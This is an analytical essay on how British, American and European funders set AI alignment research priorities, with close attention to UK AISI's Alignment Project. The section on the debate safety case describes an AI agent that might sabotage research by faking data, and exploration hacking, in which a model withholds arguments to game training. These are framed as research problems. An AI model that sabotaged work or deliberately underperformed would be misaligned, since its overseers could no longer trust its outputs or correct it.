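# Setting government research priorities for AI alignment with expert advice and room for scientists' own ideas

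## Who decides what scientists work on

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human oversight. Some of it is mathematical, such as work on when good behaviour in training gives reason to expect good behaviour afterwards. Much of it is experimental. Researchers look inside a model for the computations behind an answer, plant a hidden flaw in a model to see whether an auditor finds it, or test ways for people to check work they could not have done themselves. The governments of Britain, the United States and Canada now fund some of this research, and each has had to decide how far to choose the problems itself or let scientists propose their own.

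A government has some reason to guide what the field studies. If a university group finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, everyone affected by such models benefits, whether or not they paid for the research, and no company can charge them for it. Companies will therefore tend to fund less of this work than the public would want, and to prefer the part that improves their own products. The field is also small enough that a few dozen grants can shift what a good part of it studies. By an informal count, technical AI safety had about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022.

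Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to produce abuse, but also better at following instructions, which is most of what customers pay for. A grant for such work may improve safety a little and capability a lot, and reviewers who judge only the quality of the science have no reason to mark it down.

### Five decisions

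Arguments about "directing science" usually treat five decisions as one, though different people can make them: how much to budget for the field, whether to list problems to work on and which to include, what standard a proposal must meet to be eligible, which eligible proposals to fund, and whether scientists may change course after receiving the money.

Take an invented fund of £10 million for alignment research, which a government might set up like this:

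| Decision | What the government directs | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Ministers give £10 million over three years, for alignment only | Nothing |
| List of problems | Officials consult 30 researchers, name two problems and reserve £6 million for them | £4 million stays open to any alignment problem |
| Standard | Each proposal needs a page on how success would make AI systems easier to oversee, and how far it would also make them more capable | The argument on that page, and the method |
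| Choice among proposals | Officials fund the ranked proposals in order until the money runs out | Outside researchers do the ranking |
| Changes during a project | A scientist who wants to leave alignment altogether must ask | Methods, staff and the exact question |

The fund gives grants of £500,000 each to twelve projects on the named problems and eight on any other topic in alignment. The government has set much of the research direction, but it did not choose the projects, and a scientist whose method fails partway through a project can drop it without notifying anyone.

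Ministers can also change each setting independently. They could reserve nothing and keep the one-page test, so that scientists choose every problem but must explain why it matters. Or they could publish no list but demand quarterly milestones, which would appear to leave scientists free but restrict their work in practice. Latitude is the freedom a scientist keeps to choose the problem, choose the method and change course during the work, and a fund can offer much of one kind and little of another.

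### Open choice, targeted calls and standards

In investigator-led funding, scientists propose their own problems and reviewers choose among the proposals, normally through peer review, in which other researchers in the field assess them. In a targeted call, the funder names the problems and invites proposals on them. A call's scope rule is the sentence that determines which proposals are admissible. An expert-informed standard is a statement that the funder writes with experts and publishes, setting out which problems count or what a project must show to get money. A funder can use such a standard with an open call as easily as with a targeted call.

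The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up to fund frontier research, gives scientists about as much freedom to choose their topics as any large public funder does. Its Scientific Council writes the programme each year, and the European Commission adopts it. Under its rules for 2026 (ERC, 2025), a researcher of any nationality may propose a project in any field of science, except for nuclear energy applications, which go to a separate programme. Excellence is the sole criterion. Panels of outside experts judge whether a project addresses important scientific questions and would advance the frontier, and applicants need not supply a plan for exploiting the results. For grants to a single lead researcher, the panel first reads five pages of the proposal and a CV. It takes at most 44 proposals to a second round, where it reads the rest of each proposal and interviews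 the applicant. It must then accept or reject each project as a whole.

Applicants even determine how money is divided among fields, because each panel's share of a call's budget is proportional to the amount its applicants request. Politicians set the total budget and some limits, such as a ban on funding reproductive cloning and a rule that research must aim only at civil uses.

Total funding can change substantially without affecting scientists' freedom to choose what they study. The European Research Council (ERC) budgeted €705 million in its 2026 programme for an estimated 450 Starting Grants, which go to researchers two to seven years past the doctorate. The 2027 programme has €594 million for 373 grants, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*, but the winners will still choose their own problems.

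This openness puts alignment research at a disadvantage. The ERC's formula allocates money by demand, so a field of a few hundred researchers would get little, however urgent ministers thought the subject. Their proposals would also compete with the rest of computer science on how far they advance knowledge, with no separate credit for improving safety.

### The case for scientists' choice

Vannevar Bush directed American war research as head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and in November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how to apply its lessons in peacetime. *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) starts from the premise that new products and cures draw on a stock of basic knowledge, or "scientific capital". The US Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second, and Bush attributed the war's medical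 advances to a backlog of findings from the years before it.

Alignment draws on such a stock too, but it fits Bush's categories badly. Bush defined basic research as work done "without thought of practical ends", and alignment is named for a practical end. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the American political scientist Donald Stokes later tried to fix this part of the scheme, using Louis Pasteur as the model of a scientist who pursued deep understanding and a practical use at once. Much alignment work is of this kind, so a funder can specify the use without having settled what scientists must understand to achieve it.

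Bush's next premise was that nobody can predict the result of any one investigation, but some fraction of a large number is sure to produce useful results. That argument requires many projects and plenty of time, so Bush wanted commitments of five years or longer. An alignment funder can draw on only hundreds of researchers, while Bush had a nation's universities. AI systems also change within the life of a single grant, and a lucky discovery is less useful if it arrives after people already depend on the system it concerns.

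Another premise was that basic research belongs in universities because they shelter scientists from pressure for quick results. Universities still do this to some extent, but companies own the most capable models and much of the computing power for studying them. Without access to these, university scientists can mainly study weaker models, even if they are completely free to choose their own questions.

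Bush therefore concluded that universities and research institutes must keep control of the method and scope of their research. His phrase "the free play of free intellects" is still remembered, but he also wanted active government support in areas where the public interest is acute and private money will not do enough. His less famous list of these areas includes public health, housing, agriculture and military research, and alignment arguably belongs on it. Bush's example of how to provide this support was penicillin, which moved from laboratory to mass production in a fraction of the usual time. The government chose the problem and coordinated and paid for the drug's development, but did not dictate how any cooperating institution did its work.

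In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team of helpers must finish as fast as possible. The helpers do best working in sight of one another, because each piece one of them places shows somebody else the next move. They would get nowhere if each took a share of the pieces to work on alone, because few pieces in any one share fit together. In science, published results let researchers see and build on one another's progress. Polanyi argued that a single authority over the helpers would reduce their joint effectiveness to that of the one person in charge.

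The argument for letting scientists choose their own problems assumes that they can all see the state of the field. In alignment they can see only part of it, because companies keep many details of their models and some of their safety findings private. A public funder can help by requiring grant recipients to publish their work, without restricting which problems they choose.

It also assumes that the person closest to a gap in knowledge is the best judge of how to fill it. This largely applies to alignment. No official can know in advance that a technique for reading a model's internal workings will fail on a larger model. A student who discovers this while running an experiment should be able to try something else the next day. Pushing scientists away from the problems they know also has a drawback, which economists have measured at the US National Institutes of Health.

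Polanyi illustrated the unpredictability of science with a story from January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC discussion programme and neither could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," Polanyi concluded. Alignment research differs from relativity in that its intended use is already known, and the uncertainty is about which line of work will achieve it. That uncertainty is a stronger argument for supporting several lines of work at once than against naming the goal.

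Of Polanyi's premises, the one about scientific standards applies least well to AI. In his account, scientists can judge work that borders on their own, and because their areas of expertise overlap, their judgments form a common scientific opinion that can direct money to wherever the best work is growing. They rate a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. None of these standards measures whether a result makes an AI system easier to oversee or only more capable. Polanyi compares scientists to people working together on a jigsaw puzzle, who all want it finished. In AI, society may want some parts of the research completed well before others, so reviewers could apply Polanyi's standards correctly and still speed up the wrong part.

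The field's youth makes this harder. Polanyi warned that without sound scientific opinion, research stagnates and scientists build reputations on commonplace results. One tally, which used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, found 9 on frontier AI safety in 2019 and 954 in 2026. The field's established organisations and funders backed only 150 of the 954. The boundary with neighbouring subjects is unclear, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, most of these papers come from outside the groups that have debated longest what counts as progress, and a written standard could substitute for a shared opinion that has not had time to form.

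Polanyi offered evidence that central lists of research priorities fail. In 1945 the body that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities a letter with seven recommendations for new schools of research, which had negligible effect. The recommendation for a strong school of analytic chemistry never reached Polanyi, who was then professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. Polanyi took the episode as proof that no central authority can improve on the spontaneous growth of science. But it is one case, from a participant who had opposed the exercise from the start, and the letter gave universities no evident reason to act on it. The episode shows that advice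 without money is easy to ignore, but it hardly tests whether experts can spot a real gap.

Polanyi also makes an exception for emergencies, when scientists may all willingly turn to a public task. Someone who believes advanced AI is such an emergency could accept his whole argument and still want targeted calls, provided scientists answered them willingly.

### The case for outside criteria

In *Criteria for scientific choice*, Alvin Weinberg, a physicist and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, argued that scientists will sooner or later ask for more money than society can give, and that someone must then choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography (Weinberg, 1964). The essay first appeared in 1963, in the same journal as Polanyi's, and *Physics Today* carried a version the following March.

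Some criteria for that choice come from inside a field. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* gives two: whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. Specialists can judge both, but Weinberg's key premise was that they cannot also settle why the public should fund their field rather than another, and that this requires criteria from outside the field. These outside criteria are technological merit, which is a field's usefulness for a worthwhile technical goal; social merit, which is its bearing on human welfare and values; and scientific merit, which Weinberg used in an unusual sense to mean how much a field illuminates neighboring fields.

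Weinberg also doubted that useful surprises are common. The laser's uses came after the discovery of its principle, but Weinberg considered such cases exceptions. He stated this as a belief and did not count cases, nor did Polanyi, who offered an anecdote about relativity.

Weinberg then graded five fields. Molecular biology came out at the top. High-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but it was expensive, and Weinberg thought it was remote from other sciences and had essentially no bearing on human welfare. Crewed space flight also did badly. Nuclear energy, the main business of Weinberg's own laboratory, did well. The physicist Victor Weisskopf replied in *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), an exchange printed in *Physics Today*. Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria but rejected the verdict on high-energy physics. People can evidently agree on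 the criteria and still disagree about the grades, so publishing a list of criteria may not settle an argument over priorities.

Alignment would score very well on social merit, but its readiness is more doubtful. The nearest comparison is the behavioural sciences, which Weinberg thought had good workers and a subject of deep human importance but no clear idea of how to attack the main problems. He thought the tiny sums then going to them were about right. Someone applying his criteria strictly might therefore rate alignment near the top for importance but withhold money until the field has better starting points. The reply is that early grants are one way to find those starting points, and that waiting does little harm only if AI development is delayed too.

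In a second essay, in 1964, Weinberg added that applied research should compete for money with other means to the same end. Weinberg's example was research on contraception, which competes with buying and handing out existing contraceptives. By the same reasoning, a government should weigh alignment research against inspectors, testing and rules for developers. Alignment researchers are poorly placed to make that comparison by themselves, but they remain the natural judges of which of eighty proposals is best. Criteria for comparing whole fields offer little help with that choice.

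### The Haldane principle

Britain divides the work in much this way under the Haldane principle, which lets ministers set broad priorities but leaves researchers to judge individual proposals. The principle is named after Viscount Haldane, who chaired a review of the machinery of government in 1918, and it was a convention for decades before Parliament wrote it into law. When the government proposed the amendment to do this in February 2017, the British Academy (2017), the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, welcomed it as a way to ensure that people "with the appropriate expertise" would decide on individual proposals.

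The wording that became law, in section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, is looser. It defines the principle as the view that "decisions on individual research proposals are best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. The research councils are part of a public body called UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The Secretary of State must "have regard to" the principle when making a grant to UKRI, setting the grant's terms or giving UKRI directions, but only so far as these concern the councils' work.

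A duty to have regard to a principle is weaker than a duty to follow it. The definition does not specify who carries out the evaluation, so the expert evaluation that the British Academy expected is not required. Because the definition includes "likely impact" as well as quality, reviewers may weigh usefulness to society, which was Weinberg's concern, when they judge a single project.

The definition covers only one of the five decisions, the choice among proposals. A minister could give a research council £10 million for alignment, attach a published list of problems like the one from Britain's Alignment Project, and require a safety statement from every applicant, all without breaching the Haldane principle as written. Naming the winning projects before anyone had evaluated them would be much harder to defend. Section 103 does not apply to a fund that a government department runs itself,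 outside UKRI.

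## The UK Alignment Project and its published problem list

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and runs it, with UKRI as one of several backers. Because the fund belongs to a government department, the Haldane principle, as Parliament wrote it, would hardly stop officials from choosing both the research problems and the proposals to fund. When applications opened, AISI's alignment team published a list of problems it wanted solved and said in the same document that scientists could propose something else.

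### Finding problems by writing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing one for an AI system that outperforms the people checking it, so UK AISI's team writes sketches of safety cases. As AISI explained in May 2025, the team takes a proposed way of aligning AI, sets out the argument a developer would have to make for it, and looks for unsupported steps. It tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing discipline, such as theoretical computer science, and then to pay specialists to solve it. A complexity theorist can then contribute a proof without first forming a view on alignment as a whole.

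The team wants to steer research because the most useful project depends on what everyone else is doing. For example, a clever training method is worth little until somebody finds an affordable way to run it, and experiments on it mean more once a theory explains why it should work. Researchers find these links hard to spot and, in the team's view, therefore drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, neglecting others that matter more to the final argument. Polanyi's helpers could see where the next piece of the jigsaw went, but AISI's team is in effect arguing that alignment researchers often can't, and that an overview of how the problems connect would help them.

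The team gives no figures for this drift and may be prone to it too. Its main worked example is debate, a training method that AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, proposed with two colleagues in 2018.

A good breakdown of the alignment problem lets many people work on it at once. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, team member Pfau (2025) described how the team splits broad safety claims into subproblems and pursues them in parallel. The team believes there are already enough known problems for ten times as many theorists to work on.

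The team first chose honesty as the property to argue for, because a deceptive system can hide information its overseers need and because honesty is easier to define than most other goals. People could also ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm. To support the argument, the team wants theorems it calls asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training process with enough resources, such as good human data and training time, will produce a system that meets a given specification. It thinks tests on today's models may reveal too little about stronger ones, and that a complete formal proof of a real system's safety may be out of reach. These contestable judgments shaped the problem list.

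### The debate example

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, applied the method to an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and is slightly better at it than people. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research by faking data or slipping false claims into a paper. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, then the company resets the datacentre.

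To make the agent honest, the company trains it by debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human or a model imitating one judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that an honest debater will expose a falsehood that the judge would have missed alone. In the version the team prefers, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" gives each a probability. A developer relying on this training would have to defend four claims:

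1. The systems have learned to play the debate game well. Formally, training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither side could gain much by playing differently.
2. Systems that play well are nearly always right. At the equilibrium they make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. They stay that way in use. Developers keep training the agent on its live work, so the error rate never drifts above a slightly larger fraction, ε.
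4. An error rate of ε is too low to allow a disaster.

The last claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run and that ε is one in a thousand. About two of its actions will be bad. If getting a false paper past the company's checks requires at least twenty bad actions, sabotage is very unlikely, even if the agent makes each error as harmful as it can. Without the resets, the agent could spread twenty bad actions over ten runs.

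This reasoning works only where the stakes of each decision are low. Let ρ be the most harm that any single decision can do, and k the delay before the developers next retrain the system. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at risk. A system that could do irreparable damage in one step does not meet this condition, however rarely it errs.

The largest gap in the sketch is under the first claim. Developers can see when training has levelled off, because further training brings little improvement. But training only reinforces behaviour that a model tries. A debater might withhold an excellent counterargument to keep humans from learning of it, and its scores would still level off. Researchers call this exploration hacking. To rule it out, a developer needs an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues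 do not know how to get one. They believe exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong at this point, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and left the box for supporting evidence in their diagram blank.

The gap raises the question of how an outsider can tell whether a debater is holding back, which a machine-learning group could start studying without accepting the rest of the argument. One suggestion is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing close to its best. Checking whether this test works would first require training models to hold back on purpose, which is also on AISI's list of open problems. The question is also better defined than whether a model is "scheming", a word that researchers struggle to define.

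The team directs other gaps to other disciplines. Debate can only approximate an ideal but impractical process that would examine every argument and counterargument, so the answer must not flip when the probabilities shift slightly. The evidence box for that requirement is also blank, and the team asks theorists whether results on stabilising fragile computations could be adapted to arguments in ordinary language. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument is weak with current techniques, but it describes what is missing in the specific terms a funder needs, which is unusual.

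A commenter on the agenda post did not expect debate to work, but was glad that the exercise had still produced broadly useful subproblems. The commenter pointed out that one could equally start by asking what would make learning from human feedback work, or model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans using an internal model of its surroundings. The team replied that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. It had already written that the problems did not originate with the sketch.

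If several starting points yield much the same problems, money spent on those problems keeps its value even if debate fails, which should reassure funders. But it also means a few well-read researchers could perhaps have listed most of the problems without a safety case. The sketch is still useful because it specifies exactly what a specialist needs to solve and what they can take for granted. The exercise also seems to have changed at least one person's mind about priorities, since according to the reply it made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem than before.

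The commenter's other criticism was that some ideas are too large to define first and apply afterwards. The team had listed systematic human error as a problem, but in a detailed enough model of people almost every error is systematic. Researchers may have to develop such a concept gradually, or get it from what AI systems have learned, and a team looking for well-defined problems to give to existing disciplines may overlook that work. The team's answer was to assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, and to redesign debate so that it reports uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the result. This assumption is weaker than assuming that people's mistakes are random, but the team conceded that it is still a large one.

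### From problem list to call for proposals

When the fund opened, the team expanded its list of open problems into a much longer agenda. The Alignment Project has two broad goals. The first, which the team calls control, is to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt them. The second is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The team arranged its questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, from computational complexity and learning theory through economics and cryptography to cognitive science. One of the more practical parts, UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, asks for ways to measure AI systems on tasks that people lack the expertise, money or time to check.

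The arrangement suits people who had never worked on alignment, whom AISI most wanted to attract. The team advised readers to skip to their own subject, where an economist, for example, could find a familiar kind of question without first reading about neural networks.

The team also wrote that it had deliberately favoured areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, but it left that sentence out of the introduction on the fund's website. Much of the favoured work is theoretical, and theory scored poorly when specialists rated 105 research areas in a survey. The low scores are consistent with AISI's view that the field undervalues theory, but also with theory being less useful. A government that backs neglected work is trusting its own experts' judgement over the field's, and it should probably tell applicants and taxpayers so.

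The list describes some topics, especially debate and related methods for overseeing AI, in far more detail than others. The team warned readers not to take this as a sign of importance, since it mostly reflected what AISI's staff and collaborators had been working on. The difference in detail probably still steers applicants, because a newcomer with a few weeks to write a proposal will find it easier to start from a problem with its background and recent papers laid out than from a single line.

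The published problems are closer to suggestions than to limits on scope, and scientists could ignore them altogether. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites any project that tackles either of the two goals, and refers readers to other lists, including those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to choose the priority area closest to their proposal and said that assessors "particularly welcome" work that fits one. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) records that an applicant asked whether grants would go only to the listed areas. AISI answered that the fund sought a fit with its priorities but was open to innovative topics relevant to AI safety, so applicants could propose unlisted ideas but had to explain more.

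### How a proposal got through

Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply, usually for £50,000 to £1 million. They first submitted an expression of interest of up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget.

AISI's "research sponsors", who are experts on its own staff, assessed these against five criteria, and a proposal had to pass all of them:

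- **Relevance:** it fits the fund's objectives and defines its problem clearly.
- **Feasibility:** the method could work within the time and budget.
- **Innovation:** it goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
- **Actionability:** it has tangible outputs and a plausible route to use.
- **Capacity:** the team has the skills and track record, and its costs are reasonable.

The actionability criterion seems hard for theorists to meet, because a proof about an idealised debate may go unused for years. However, AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term effects. None of the five criteria covers how much a project would make AI more capable as well as safer.

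Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for about a month on a full proposal. The sponsor could advise on the question, the method, the risks and the budget. AISI probably had its most direct influence on the science at this stage, since a scientist who wants a grant has a strong reason to take a sponsor's suggestions. Newcomers may also have got the most help here, because a good economist can easily misjudge what an AI developer could use, and a specialist can point this out while the proposal is being written.

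AISI excluded sponsors from the independent panel that assessed the finished proposals. This was to avoid "advocacy bias", as sponsors would have been judging work they had helped to write. The panel made recommendations, and a separate selection board made the final decisions.

AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners, announced in February 2026, were in eight countries. At most one in eight applications was shortlisted, but about six in ten of those were funded. AISI's own staff therefore made about 95% of the rejections, before the independent panel had seen any applications. Staff had one week between the deadline and the first-stage results, although some applications will have arrived earlier. At the European Research Council, outside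 panels do the initial screening as well as the final selection.

AISI's researchers specialise in alignment, so this was a form of peer review. But they work for the organisation that wrote the priorities, and they chose applications partly by how well they fit those priorities. Applicants rejected at the first stage got no individual feedback, so a scientist with an unusual idea could not tell whether it was weak or merely unfamiliar to the reader. To check whether its own preferences were affecting the selection, AISI could send a random sample of first-stage rejections to the outside panel and see how many the panel would have kept.

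The budget also affected which proposals won. Irving wrote on social media that the team had found about 100 very promising applications and was £13–17 million short of what it needed. New backers then supplied £12 million, raising the total from £15 million to £27 million. Some of the 41 proposals rejected at the last stage may have failed for lack of money. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 winners, the average grant was £450,000.

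### What the money bought

AISI described three of the winners to show the range of the portfolio, so they are not a representative sample. One is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that is building a system called Scientist AI. Part of the system tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, which should help the model separate fact from opinion. Another part proposes hypotheses for a checker to test, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it pursues hidden aims.

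Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Their project models how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time, and what trade-offs this brings. They are also studying "memory design". Developers can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which no employer can do to a person, and this may give them ways to influence its behaviour that economists have not had to consider. The project is close to what AISI's method was meant to achieve, which was to have established researchers from other fields work on parts of alignment that suit their tools.

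At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Existing optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. With Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, the outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. The team will test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether it can steer training away from simpler, misaligned solutions. It will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks, a core component of modern language models, speeds up training and improves performance. Any developer would want those gains, whatever its view of alignment. The project may well deserve its grant, but the case for it depends on the balance between safety and capability, and AISI's criteria do not include that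 balance.

Winners had considerable freedom to choose a problem but less once they had started work. AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, and sponsors typically hold monthly calls with the researchers. A team that cannot finish must tell the fund, which may stop paying or ask for some of the money back unless the reasons are good. If the lead scientist moves to another university, the agreement ends. Most projects last between 6 and 24 months, and UK AISI's *How to apply* sets a default of one year. Bush wanted public support for basic research to last at least five years.

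How much this restricts scientists in practice depends on the sponsor. A sponsor who understands the work may accept that a method has failed and agree to a new milestone over the phone. The short length of the grants is harder to work around, because hiring a postdoctoral researcher can take months. In response to complaints, AISI let applicants include recruitment in their timetables or start later.

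### The advisory board

Seven researchers sit on the fund's advisory board: Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Zico Kolter, Andrea Lincoln, Sydney Levine, Marcelo Mattar and Buck Shlegeris. The government's descriptions of their role vary. The UK government's launch press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, described the project as "guided by" the board. Seven months later, the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described it as "led by" the board. On the fund's website, UK AISI wrote that the advisers would guide its "direction and research focus".

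The application rules do not give the seven advisers any decisions to make. Research sponsors choose the shortlist, the independent panel makes recommendations, and the selection board decides. AISI's guidance does not name the members of the panel or the selection board, or connect either body with the advisers. On the published evidence, the advisers can influence the agenda but do not choose projects, so "led by" overstates their role.

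Two of the project's advisers have ties to organisations that received or gave money. Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch that Kolter is a member of OpenAI's board, and OpenAI later became a major donor. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, and there is no sign that either adviser influenced an award. In a field this small, most people qualified to advise on priorities will have a stake in some of the projects. AISI could deal with this by publishing what the advisory board recommended, who sat on the selection board, and who recused themselves from which decisions.

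### Company money in a public fund

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start, with Amazon offering up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total.

The companies bring computing power that university groups lack, and the late donations paid for projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the big developers have no special advantage in many useful kinds of research, and that outside work would matter most if today's dominant methods fail to scale. This is a good argument for paying outside researchers to pursue ideas that OpenAI would not pursue itself.

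A company that sells AI might prefer research that improves its products, or that leaves its own models out of the experiments. Under the fund's rules, each backer may score applications by its own criteria. Every successful application must also pass AISI's five tests, so a backer presumably could not get a bad proposal funded. But it could have significant influence over which good ones were funded, because the shortlist had 101 applications and there was money for only 60.

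OpenAI said that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could afford. The timing supports this. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its gift, and AISI's team had read them all before it sought more money. The non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy also helps to administer the grant. None of this shows whether or how Anthropic or the other early backers used their right to score.

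A company that funded only the projects it preferred might still do little harm to the overall portfolio. If AISI would have funded those projects anyway, it could spend its own money on others. The portfolio shifts towards the company's interests only when the company pays for projects that AISI would have rejected in favour of better ones. Outsiders could check for this if AISI published each backer's criteria and which grants each backer paid for.

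Restrictions on publication are a more immediate concern. AISI told applicants that these would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that they should clarify any requirements before releasing results. For-profit applicants may receive venture capital in exchange for equity, and would then face further limits on publishing commercially sensitive work. Such restrictions would keep even more safety findings private. AISI could avoid most of these restrictions by requiring a public paper from every grant, with narrow exceptions for security.

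### After the first round

When AISI announced the 60 awards, it promised that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI was saying on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run "further academic grant programs". It gave no subject, budget or date for these.

AISI could build on an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund. It opened in March 2025 as a £5 million programme, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and covers subjects such as the misuse of AI and attacks on the safeguards that companies build into their models. UK AISI's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits, four priority areas, and the same two stages with research sponsors. The fund is also open to proposals outside the priority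 areas. Applicants must offer research that would not happen without the grant. This would have been a useful test for the Alignment Project too, since some of that project's winners are well-known professors with other sources of money. But the Challenge Fund is smaller, offers smaller grants, and was not designed to bring mathematicians and economists into alignment.

The home page gives no reason for dropping the second round, but AISI had by then lost many of the people who would have run it. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced a move back to California for family reasons and said a new alignment non-profit would follow. *Import AI 461*, a June 2026 newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reported that researchers from AISI's alignment team had formed that non-profit with a research group called Timaeus (Clark, 2026). It was first named Sequent and is now called Resolution.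 Another of its founders, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to a MATS profile page.

Resolution has far more money than the Alignment Project, the fund its founders left. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a philanthropic grant of $108 million, plus another $52 million if hiring goes well and Resolution needs the computing power. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its donation, the full sum is about £119 million, more than four times what the Alignment Project raised from all its backers. Resolution plans to spend most of it on its own research, with a small budget for grants to others.

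AISI relied on one team to write the agenda, shortlist the applicants and coach them. This gave the fund unusual expertise for a government scheme, but left few people to carry on when the team broke up. The problem list is still public, and another funder could use it now. It is harder to hand over the team's ability to distinguish promising proposals from fashionable ones. AISI will need that judgement again soon, because most of the 60 projects are due to deliver their final reports in 2027 or later.

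## The US National Science Foundation and a safety standard for every proposal

UK AISI listed problems it wanted solved and let scientists propose others. Two years earlier, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, had set a safety standard for every proposal instead of listing problems. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme let scientists propose work on almost any system that included machine learning, as long as they explained what safety meant for that system and how they would demonstrate it. The standard reflected goals that NSF shared with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF applied it to two rounds of proposals, due in May 2023 and January 2024.

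### What every proposal had to contain

NSF's 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, required four labelled sections: components, rationale, safety plan and validation. If a proposal lacked any of them, NSF returned it without review. A hypothetical project on a hospital device that sets insulin doses shows what the sections involved.

The applicants would first describe the parts of the device that learn from data, such as a network that predicts blood sugar, and explain why learning suits the task. For the rationale, they would say in plain English what safety means for the whole device, which NSF called "end-to-end" safety, and why it matters. They might promise that fewer than one dose in 100,000 pushes a patient's blood sugar dangerously low. An accurate prediction would not be enough, because the pump could still misread it. The definition of safety could be mathematical, with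 error bounds, or based on measured results.

The safety plan would set out the conditions under which the promise holds, for example that the sensor is never more than 10% wrong and that nurses record every meal. It would also describe an automated or partly automated technique for establishing how safe the device is, such as a program that searches for combinations of readings that lead to a harmful dose. In the last section, the applicants would explain how they plan to validate that technique with simulations, prototypes and tests on real equipment, which could be small-scale.

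The stated conditions probably helped reviewers most. If nurses often forget to record meals, for example, the guarantee is of little use, and a reviewer who knows hospitals can point this out before NSF spends any money.

Together the four sections amount to a small safety case. NSF said it would consider the programme successful if developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and back this up with rigorous evidence. AISI later sketched safety cases itself and paid scientists to fill the gaps, whereas NSF asked each applicant to supply the whole argument for a system of their choice. This gave scientists more freedom to choose their problem, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the projects fitted together.

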